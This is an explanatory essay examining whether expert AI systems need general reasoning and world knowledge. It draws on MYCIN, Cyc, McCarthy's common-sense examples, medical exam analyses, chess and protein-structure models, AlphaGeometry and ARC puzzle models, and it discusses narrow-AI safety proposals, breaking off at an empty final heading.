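# Whether expert AI models need general reasoning and world knowledge

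## What it means for expertise to depend on general ability

AI models now draft legal memoranda, answer questions from doctors, repair software and interpret experimental results. The models that do this work best are mostly general models, trained on data from many fields and used in all of them. The same model can answer a tax question, respond to a question about chest pain and write a limerick. Nobody has yet settled whether their expertise requires that breadth or whether the breadth is a by-product of how companies build models. The answer affects how small and cheap an expert system can be, and whether a government could allow expert systems while forbidding more general ones.

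Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observed that the most competent systems in any domain were general systems, and that the best coding models also contained many facts about Roman history and home cooking. Later test results are mostly consistent with this, at least for work done in language. On *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks with detailed marking schemes, Claude Opus 4.6 led in law with 65.54% and GPT-5.4 led in finance with 84.65%. No model led in every field, but both of these are general models. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which requires models to combine scientific knowledge with images of experimental evidence, reports average scores of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four models specialised in science. Those averages mix models of different sizes and ages, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gap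 comes from specialisation.

There are exceptions in medicine. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B scored above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on HealthBench Hard, a set of health questions chosen because leading models struggle with them, but below both on a companion test that reflects clinicians' real requests. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians who did not know which system had written each answer rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, as more accurate and more useful than three leading general models. However, developers typically make specialised models by adapting general ones, as Michaud and colleagues noted, and KMed-31B was also built on an existing base model.

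The question matters for AI safety because several proposals for limiting dangerous AI depend on keeping expertise while giving up some breadth. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, proposed regulating systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means expert-level performance at whatever the system does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence and would need safety audits. A system with all three properties would need a formal proof that people can control it. The Institute argues that tools built for specific problems can deliver almost all the benefits that companies promise from artificial general intelligence. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a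 longer essay, makes the same argument and says "we may lose surprisingly little". *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes systems that have large effects but stay inside a chosen domain. The blogger starship006 (2024), reviewing the policy plan *A Narrow Path*, says one of the plan's conditions is a limit that would keep AI below superhuman level at general tasks.

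There are decent reasons to want narrow systems. Michaud and colleagues suggest that they may have fewer dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, and may be easier to understand and verify. A system also needs a wide range of skills to act on its own in the world, so people would be less likely to lose control of one that lacks them.

But the argument's leading examples, AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo, do closed tasks, whose inputs, outputs and measure of success people fixed in advance. The benefits on the Institute's list include better education, and teaching is open-ended because a pupil's question, the facts that bear on it and what counts as a good answer can all be unforeseen. Success at closed tasks is therefore weak evidence about teaching. Neither the Institute nor Keep The Future Human insists on total narrowness, however. The Institute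 would allow systems that are both general and intelligent, under stricter guarantees, and Keep The Future Human points to many designs between the totally narrow and the fully general. How much the proposals need to assume depends on how much breadth expert work turns out to require.

### Expertise, reasoning and knowledge of the world

Domain expertise is the ability to do the work of one field, such as medicine or law, at a professional's level. General reasoning means drawing conclusions, planning and checking steps in ways that apply across fields. World knowledge covers facts about people, things and events outside the expert's field. Common sense is the part of world knowledge that almost every adult has and people rarely write down.

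Suppose a heart patient writes to her clinic that she left out her water tablets on Sunday because of the long coach trip to her sister's. Knowing that water tablets are diuretics and that skipping them can let fluid build up is domain expertise. Knowing that a coach may have no usable toilet is common sense. Connecting the two, and working out that she will probably skip the tablets again on the way home, is general reasoning. These abilities are sometimes harder to separate. A doctor who rules out diagnoses one at a time reasons much as a mechanic does, and if a model learned to do this from case reports, it is hard to say whether it learned medicine or reasoning.

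A specialist model is one that developers trained or adapted for one field, whatever else it can do. A narrow model is competent in only one field. AlphaFold is both. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) lists Med-PaLM 2 among the models that companies fine-tuned on curated medical data. That fine-tuning makes it a specialist, but is not intended to remove its ability to discuss subjects outside medicine, such as a lease.

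Policy writing does not always distinguish narrow capability from narrow purpose. Keep The Future Human defines narrow AI partly by its limited scope of capability and its need for retraining before taking on a new task. A Future of Life Institute statement on the website of US Senator Chuck Schumer defines it by purpose, as any system designed and optimised for a specific task or for use in a specific domain. A medical chatbot built on a general model would be narrow under the Institute's definition but not under Keep The Future Human's.

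### How developers add breadth and take it away

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, it lowers the loss

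$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $x_t$ for the $t$-th of $N$ tokens. The text is its own answer key, so nobody has to label it. *Virtual medicine* contrasts this with most other medical AI, which learns a specific task from labelled data in one field. In a general model, medical facts, grammar and celebrity gossip all enter the same parameters by the same procedure.

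In continued pretraining, developers train a pretrained model further with the same next-token objective, using documents from one field, such as journal articles and clinical guidelines. The model learns many of the field's facts and phrasings, but the updates also change parameters that other abilities depend on. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), this training raised the models' scores on medical benchmarks but reduced their ability to follow instructions.

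Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, for less time than pretraining took, on examples of the desired task, such as a patient's question with a good answer or a contract with a list of its risky clauses. The calculation is usually the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer counts towards the loss. Companies fine-tune once to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and a hospital or start-up may fine-tune again to turn the assistant into a specialist. A few thousand examples can change a model's responses a great deal, but they could hardly teach medicine to a model that had not already learned language.

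Reinforcement learning often follows. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them (an answer key, a program that runs the code, or a second model trained on people's preferences), and the update makes the highly rated attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply the intermediate reasoning, so the model can find methods that no example showed it. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own tests, describes the approach as promising for expert-level medicine because a model trained this way did best on the hardest exam in its comparison. However, if a model never produces a correct diagnosis, the update has no correct attempt to reinforce. This is a practical reason to start with a model that already has broad abilities.

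Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher provides a full probability distribution, perhaps 70% on one drug, 20% on a close relative and the rest spread over everything else. The student learns by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_v p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$, where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. The sum is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the teacher was a general model, then even a small medical student trained only on medical prompts learned from a general model's outputs, so its success doesn't prove that medical data alone would have been enough.

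Pruning removes parts of a trained network, such as neurons, to make it smaller or to narrow its range of abilities. One simple method is to switch off each part in turn, measure how much the loss on the wanted task changes, remove the parts that matter least, and then train the network briefly to recover lost performance. Removing parts makes the network smaller, but it narrows the range of abilities only to the extent that different abilities depend on different parts. Michaud and colleagues tested whether abilities are separated in this way in toy networks and a small language model.

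### Four questions that need separate answers

"Does an expert model need general ability?" can mean any of the following:

1. Does doing the task use general ability?
2. Does learning the task require broad data?
3. Does the specialist perform better than the general model?
4. Can developers remove the generality afterwards?

People answer these questions with different kinds of evidence. They can examine real cases to see what a correct answer drew on, train a model from scratch on a single field's data to see whether it learns, or compare finished models on benchmarks. They can also try to remove a model's general ability and see whether its expertise survives. That test has to measure the model outside its field as well as inside it, because a model that still does medicine well may have kept its other abilities too.

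MedGemma is a medical model fine-tuned from Google's general model, Gemma. *MedMeta* (2026) had both models write the conclusions of meta-analyses, which are papers that pool the results of earlier studies. When the models had to work from memory, language models acting as judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly higher than Gemma's. When the models were given source material, neither the human experts nor the automatic judges found a significant difference.

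Whether a specialized model outperforms a general one depends on which general model it is compared with. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that a small version of MedGemma improved on its base model by about 17% in relative terms, but Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the best average score. The comparison is uneven because the small MedGemma has about half as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. Still, a developer could conclude from these results that the fine-tuning was worthwhile, while a hospital choosing between the two models could conclude that it should buy the general one.

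If the chatbot wins both comparisons, the win would reflect both broad and medical training, because its parent model went through broad pretraining before any medical tuning began. It would not show that medical data alone is enough to learn medicine.

If the chatbot did need broad data to learn, that also would not show that it uses all that breadth once trained. A medical student in Lyon has to read French before she can study cardiology, but she uses very little French to read a heart trace. The chatbot might likewise need a great deal of general text to learn its skills, then use only a small part of what it learned to answer questions about doses. The message about the coach trip is different, because the chatbot needs common sense when it writes the answer.

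Whether some of a model's general knowledge can be removed is another separate question. A chatbot that needs to know about coaches doesn't need Roman history, so some of the breadth could go even if some has to stay. Ordinary fine-tuning may not remove much of it. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune from the Llama-3.1-8B family, with its general counterpart, and attributed the difference to fine-tuning having re-weighted existing knowledge without reorganising it. The fine-tuned model was also worse at medical jargon. One family of small models is limited evidence, but the result is consistent with the view that a specialist is a general model with a changed emphasis.

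If attempts to remove a model's other abilities without harming its medical ability failed, that would not prove that medical ability depends on the others, because the network might store unrelated abilities in the same neurons. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. Today's models may seem general because they contain a large collection of task-specific circuits, in which case a developer could in principle transfer the medical ones to a smaller model. Or their intelligence may come from a single unified algorithm, in which case it could be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

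A bill now before the US Congress shows why it matters which question one asks. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules in place. The bill is in committee and is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The House version generally covers systems whose training took at least $10^{25}$ operations, and nobody could train, modify or fine-tune them during the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A developer could not turn such a model into a medical chatbot during the pause, but could still train a smaller model on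 medical text alone. Whether that would produce a competent chatbot is the question about learning. The permanent ban also covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to show the banned breadth of ability, so it would still seem to apply to a model of that strength that had been narrowed to medicine, if a little retraining restored its other abilities.

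## Where medical, legal and coding work draws on everyday knowledge

We can learn what expert work uses by looking at programs that had expertise and very little else. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s built many of these, called expert systems, by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if/then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. When a rule's pattern matched the facts on file about a patient, the program carried out the rule's action, such as asking for a test result or recommending a drug.

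Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program as good as a competent practitioner at many useful tasks, and that as many again would take it much of the way to the level of the best experts. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) compared the drugs that the program MYCIN chose for ten meningitis cases with those chosen by nine human prescribers. Eight specialists judged the choices blind and gave MYCIN an acceptability rating of 65%. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who was not an enthusiast for such systems, reported that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians when people used it as intended, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease.

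In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) examined what MYCIN lacked, starting with its ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for. The ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were missing in a sense, because the program stored facts about the current patient but could not compare one patient with another.

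His main example was cholera. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, and without treatment for that the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended.

The error is partly a gap in medical knowledge, which a programmer could fix by adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids. But in *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), another part of the same lecture, McCarthy traced it to a more general gap, MYCIN's lack of any representation of events in time. Without one, MYCIN could not represent a drug working slowly while the disease worked quickly, estimate when a patient might go home, or answer the question "what will happen if I give this patient penicillin?" The cholera rule would not help with other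 diseases where the outcome depends on whether the treatment or the disease acts faster.

MYCIN did well despite this because the doctors who supplied its rules had already used common sense to think through what each treatment does to a patient, and the rules recorded their conclusions. In a letter to Lenat and Feigenbaum, McCarthy (1987) asked whether someone could teach MYCIN about time by adding rules, or would have to rewrite it. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that programmers could transfer its existing rules more or less intact. If he was right, a program can store medical rules separately from everyday knowledge, even though good medical advice needs both.

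### Cyc and the breadth hypothesis

AI researchers called systems like MYCIN brittle because they worked well on the kinds of cases their builders had foreseen and failed abruptly on others. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. They also described a factory scheduling program that has to schedule work on a milling machine after someone accidentally drills a hole through its base plate. Most people would see that the machine can still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A typical expert system could not adapt, because its builders had represented the machine at a single level of detail and left out the plate.

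Their remedy, the Breadth Hypothesis, holds that intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit tries what she knows about electronics in general, then what she knows about the manufacturer's other products, and eventually switches the circuit off and on.

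Lenat and Feigenbaum said that most of a program's power still came from knowledge of its own task, and they did not think breadth could replace that expertise. Dendral, an early program that worked out the structure of molecules, had 42,867,912 candidate structures for one compound when it used only the limits of three-dimensional space. Successive additions of chemical knowledge reduced these to one. Lenat and Feigenbaum also admitted that they had much less hard evidence for the value of breadth than for the value of expertise.

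Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, was supposed to provide everyday knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, planned to write down both the facts in an encyclopedia and those it takes for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that fewer than a million entries would be enough to improve performance significantly, and that writing them would take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. They expected the program to learn faster after that by reading, and eventually by doing its own research.

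*CYC: A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure* (Lenat, 1995) reports that, by the mid-1990s, a person-century of work on Cyc had produced about a million hand-written axioms covering some 100,000 concepts. Liu's essay *Cyc*, written after 40 years of the project, puts the totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the forecast labour and four times the forecast spending, before adjusting for inflation. Liu found no evidence that the system had general intelligence, and says that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. According to the essay excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came.

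Cyc did have paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged possible insider dealing from an organisational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other years before. The inference relied on knowing that people who sit together know each other, which a compliance manual is unlikely to mention. But the company's staff had to interview specialists and load documents for each new customer.

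The history of Cyc is good evidence against writing down common sense by hand, but weaker evidence about whether expert work needs common sense. To test that, someone would have to compare an expert system with and without Cyc's general knowledge, on both ordinary and strange cases. Pretraining later gave language models a lot of the same kind of knowledge without anyone writing it out as rules.

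In his letter, McCarthy also disagreed with Lenat and Feigenbaum about reasoning. They held that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated new reasoning method, because strategies for reasoning are themselves just more knowledge. McCarthy gave the example of a program that has an entry for horses and an entry for children's parties, with nothing to connect them. If someone proposes to bring a horse to a birthday party and offer rides, the program has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, what to do about frightened children, and whether everybody should watch while each child takes a turn. McCarthy thought that this required logic or something equivalent to bring the two bodies of knowledge together, and so a program needs general reasoning as well as a large stock of facts.

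### A breathless mechanic, a penguin and a text message

This section follows some expert work one step at a time. The labels below are rough, because a single step can use several abilities.

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an exam question about a 45-year-old mechanic who suddenly became short of breath while repairing a neighbour's ploughing tractor. He reports no history of asthma and does not smoke. He is pale and sweating, his pupils are contracted, his pulse is 65 and he wheezes throughout both lungs. The question asks for the best treatment. A doctor might reach the answer as follows.

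1. She reads the note and understands that "denies" means only that the patient said he had no such history. This is language, with a usage peculiar to medicine.
2. She thinks of where a ploughing tractor works. Farmers spray their fields, and a man repairing the machine gets whatever is on it on his hands. This is world knowledge, and the question never mentions a chemical.
3. She recognises that narrow pupils, sweating and wheezing together suggest poisoning with an organophosphate, a type of insecticide that overstimulates certain nerves. This is domain expertise.
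4. She considers asthma, which would explain the wheeze but not the pupils, and drops it. This is general reasoning applied to medical facts.
5. She gives atropine, usually with a second antidote, and has someone remove his contaminated clothes. This is domain expertise again.

A program could skip the second step and still answer correctly, because the signs are distinctive enough for a MYCIN-style rule to go straight from them to the poison. A model might also learn from medical texts alone that tractors in exam questions tend to mean pesticides, without knowing much about farms. World knowledge matters more if the mechanic telephones instead, because nobody has examined his pupils and someone has to think to ask what was on the tractor.

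The legal case adapts an example from McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984). A customer orders "a cage for my bird", the builder delivers one without a top, and the customer refuses to pay. Interpreting the order takes knowledge of language, but its words don't mention a top. It also takes world knowledge to recognize that most birds fly and that an open cage won't hold them. Domain expertise is needed for the legal rule, which in many countries is that goods must suit the purpose the buyer made known, so the customer wins.

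Now suppose that the builder does add a top, and the customer refuses to pay the full price because his bird is a penguin. McCarthy says that the judge will side with the builder, unless the customer had told him that the bird couldn't fly. The general reasoning here is of a kind that McCarthy called nonmonotonic. In ordinary deductive logic, new premises never cancel an old conclusion:

$$\text{if } A \vdash p, \text{ then } A \cup B \vdash p,$$

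where $A$ and $B$ are sets of premises and $A \vdash p$ means that $p$ follows from $A$. "It is a bird, so it needs a top" does not work like this, because learning that the bird is a penguin defeats the conclusion. It is hard to see how legal rules alone could settle this dispute. The legal question is what the parties could take for granted, and the answer depends on what ordinary people know about birds. A lawyer could write a rule for penguins, but the next dispute would be about something else.

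For a coding example, suppose a dentist's receptionist writes to the clinic's programmer, "Can you stop the reminders going out in the middle of the night?" He understands from her language that she means the text messages to patients, and that she doesn't want them to stop altogether. He uses world knowledge to recognize that people are also asleep at five in the morning, although she didn't mention it. If the program holds every night-time message until nine, a patient with an eight o'clock appointment will get her reminder too late. He needs general reasoning to notice this and see that some messages have to go out the evening before. He needs domain expertise only after that, to find the scheduled job, convert the server's clock to local time and test what happens when the clocks change.

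By that point he could write a specification: send between 8 am and 8 pm local time, and for appointments before 10 am send at 6 pm the previous day. A coding model could implement this specification without any information about when people sleep. A model given only the receptionist's message would need that information to set the hours itself.

### When a person or a form supplies the common sense

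The specification illustrates the main reply to McCarthy, which is that expert work may need common sense but the program doesn't have to supply it. McCarthy accepted much of this. He said that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limits. In the discussion after his lecture, he said that the physician was supposed to supply it and that he wasn't sure whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He added that many useful programs, including chess programs, do without it. A member of the audience proposed a stricter standard, that the patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense.

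The arrangement works well when the inputs are structured. MYCIN's users answered its questions with single words or set phrases, and the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from 1978, opens with a yes-or-no question. The physician had already listened to the patient's story and converted it into an organism, a site and a fever. That conversion took common sense, so the program needed little of its own. Laboratory results and the numbered boxes of a tax return work in much the same way.

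A form only has places for what its designers foresaw, though. Scientists came to understand the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and the program answered the names of new bacteria with "unrecognized response". A doctor could see that failure. The cholera case is worse because the program accepted the input and returned advice that looked like any other, so only someone who already knew that cholera patients need fluids would notice the omission. For this reason, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (McCarthy, 1983) argues that until programs have common sense, a human has to judge whether a program is usable in a given situation. The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether doctors could do this reliably. Some would have been happy to sell MYCIN to doctors if somebody kept its data up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable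 outside experiments because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

When a system reads free text, no person converts the input for it first. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York." Grammar alone doesn't settle who was flying. A reader has to know roughly how big the statue is and that people travel by plane. Patients' messages, contracts and bug reports are full of such sentences, so a system that reads them directly needs some of the knowledge that MYCIN's users provided. If the user is a patient rather than a doctor, there may also be nobody to catch an answer that leaves out the fluids.

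Business documents fall somewhere in between. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), a post by a computer science researcher, discusses assigning invoices to the right account. A general model can read the supplier's name and the total, but the property code and ledger account almost never appear on the page, because the supplier doesn't know them. The context may be in an old email. The post argues that a model trained only on a company's invoices would copy patterns without understanding them, and recommends specialising a general model instead. This is a practitioner's opinion, not an experimental result. The missing codes are also private company knowledge rather than common sense, so the example supports the need for more field knowledge at least as well as the need for breadth.

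### What medical exam questions demand

Like a form, an exam contains relevant facts that its author has already chosen, and it usually lists the possible answers. To find out which abilities such questions require, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, had experts mark language models' step-by-step answers to medical questions. They found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, could often read the question, reason about it and recall expert knowledge.

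Thapa and colleagues classified the questions instead. MedXpertQA is a set of medical questions that experts had labelled as mainly requiring reasoning (1,861) or mainly requiring knowledge (589). They used most of these to train PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the label. On 100 held-back questions, the classifier matched the experts' labels 81% of the time. A different medical expert matched them 79% of the time, so the classifier was about as reliable as a person, though people don't agree very closely either. The researchers then ran it on 11 sets of test questions, and it classed 4,138 of the 12,609 questions (32.8%) as reasoning-heavy.

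The share varied enormously from one test to another:

| Question set | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 4.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| NEJM (questions drawn from a medical journal) | 603 | 45.4% |
| MedQA-USMLE (US licensing exam) | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedBullets (exam revision, four options) | 308 | 97.7% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of question sets. MedMCQA makes up a third of all the questions, and without it the reasoning-heavy share would be about 45%. The labels also partly track question length, since a simple formula using only word count got 72% of them right.

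Models did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the knowledge-heavy ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, answered 56.9% of the knowledge-heavy questions correctly and 44.8% of the reasoning-heavy ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model, scored 77.0% and 68.9%, respectively. Thapa and colleagues think gaps in reasoning matter more than gaps in factual knowledge, because a model can look up a fact more easily than it can look up how to weigh competing diagnoses.

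They also tested whether models could abandon a wrong first guess, which is close to what the penguin case requires. They started each model's answer with a wrong option and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. The medical model MedReason's overall score fell from 50.4% to 24.4%, while o4-mini's barely moved, from 74.4% to 74.3%. Training can reduce this weakness in small medical models. When the researchers put similar false starts into about a quarter of the training examples for another 8-billion-parameter model, its relative loss shrank from 19.3% to 4.9%, although that model too had started from general pretraining.

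These shares describe exams and don't measure how much of a doctor's work uses general reasoning or common sense. "Knowledge" in this classification mostly means medical and biological facts, such as which element causes a particular disease in livestock. It has no category for everyday knowledge, such as knowing that farmers spray their fields. The mechanic's case counts as reasoning-heavy, although a doctor could use all four abilities to solve it. The exam also gives the candidate the details about the tractor, the pupils and the pulse, whereas in a clinic somebody has to find out about the tractor.

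## Fields where expert systems need no language or common sense

Chess is a good test of whether a program can be an expert without language or any knowledge of the world outside its field. The board shows almost every fact that matters for the next move, the rules fix which moves are legal, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Chess programs have become experts this way, and people have built similar programs for predicting protein structures and for solving olympiad geometry problems and some visual puzzles.

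### Chess from positions alone

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the design that language models use, on chess positions alone, with no ordinary text. The positions came from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For each position, the chess program Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move. A single copy of Stockfish would have taken about 24 years to produce all 15.3 billion estimates.

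The network's input is a position, written as 77 symbols, together with one possible move. Its output is a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance, from near 0% to near 100%. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected chance of winning:

$$\hat a(s)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{128} v_i\,p_\theta(i\mid s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $a$ is a legal move, $v_i$ is the winning chance that range $i$ stands for, and $p_\theta(i\mid s,a)$ is the probability the network gives to that range. Unlike Stockfish, the program does not work through the opponent's possible replies.

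The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts the score. Player A's expected share of the points against player B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

so a player with a 400-point lead should take about 91% of the points. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have done this by memorising them.

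Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. People also tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games it had nearly won. When several moves looked certain to win, it could switch aimlessly between plans. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

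It also learned from Stockfish's judgments, but a program doesn't need a stronger expert to copy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, trains its networks on games it plays against itself. One of them, BT4, plays at grandmaster level without looking ahead, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). BT4's input is the 64 squares of the board.

### Protein structures

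A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and much of what it does in the body depends on that shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) presented the second version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The program takes this sequence and similar sequences from related proteins, lined up position by position. It returns three-dimensional coordinates for all the protein's heavier atoms (*Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling*).

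The related sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together during evolution. One part of the network looks for these patterns, and a second part builds the three-dimensional model. The program then feeds its output back in three times to refine it, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. The program learned from protein sequences and from structures that biologists had determined by experiment.

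Researchers check such predictions in CASP, a regular test that began in 1994. Participants receive protein sequences and predict the structures while other groups determine the real ones by experiment. Independent assessors then compare the two, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's total score was 244.0 and the second-place team's was 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

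*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) describes running AlphaFold on almost all human proteins. Decades of laboratory work had produced structures for 17% of the amino acids in these proteins. AlphaFold's predictions are not all equally reliable, but it did useful scientific work on a very large scale even though it could not read a sentence about proteins.

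### Olympiad geometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a language model, but the model learned only a formal language for geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system combines this model with a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it can derive nothing new.

The engine often gets stuck because a proof needs a point that isn't in the problem. Suppose triangle ABC has AB equal to AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine can then finish the proof. On harder problems, the language model adds another point each time the engine runs out of deductions.

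There were far too few machine-readable geometry proofs to learn this from, so the researchers generated their own:

1. A program draws a random set of premises about points, lines and circles.
2. The deduction engine derives everything that follows from them.
3. For each derived statement $N$, the program traces back to the smallest set of premises $P$ that $N$ needs, and records the steps of the proof, $G(N)$. The training example is the triple $(P, N, G(N))$.
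4. Some points in $P$ play a part in the proof, although nobody needs them to state $N$. The program moves these from the premises into the proof, so the language model learns to supply them.

This produced 100 million different proofs, about 9 million of which included added points. The language model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 tokens. It trained on all the proofs, then again on the 9 million with added points.

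The researchers tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and compared it with several alternatives:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 |
| Deduction engine with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
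| Deduction engine with human rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The small geometry model helped the engine solve 11 more problems, while GPT-4, a general model that was probably many times larger, helped it solve one more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which learned the engine's language from instructions and a few examples. But the result shows that a model can learn to make inventive moves in a proof, which mathematicians often regard as the creative part, from data about geometry alone.

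### Puzzles meant to test general reasoning

The ARC puzzles are a more surprising case because they are supposed to measure general reasoning. Each shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 is the original set, and ARC-AGI-2 is harder.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, built the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle $x$, its current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, which are numbers and not words. A single small network $f$ updates the notes six times and then the answer:

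$$z \leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \text{ (six times)},\qquad y \leftarrow f(y,z).$$

The model repeats this in up to 16 rounds of improvement. It trained on ARC puzzles and 160 related ones, with 1,000 variations of each, made by changing the colours or by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading general models at the time, scored 37.0% and 4.9%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the paper won first prize in the competition's paper awards.

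*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that the model was less flexible than these scores suggest. The researchers studied a public version that scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1. The model receives an identifier for each puzzle along with the grids, and when they replaced the identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. They suspect that the model uses the identifier to retrieve a method specific to that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to confirm this. Repeated refinement added little to the score, since the first step alone gave 38.25%. Voting added more, as the model normally attempts 1,000 variations of each puzzle and gives the most common answer, and it scored 29.25% with a single attempt.

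The design also had to change from one type of puzzle to another. One version solved 87.4% of extremely hard sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, but the same design solved none of the mazes in another test. A different version solved 85.3% of the mazes. These networks show that a program can do something like multi-step reasoning without language or world knowledge, but they are weaker evidence that a small network can learn reasoning that carries over to new kinds of problems.

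### What these tasks have in common

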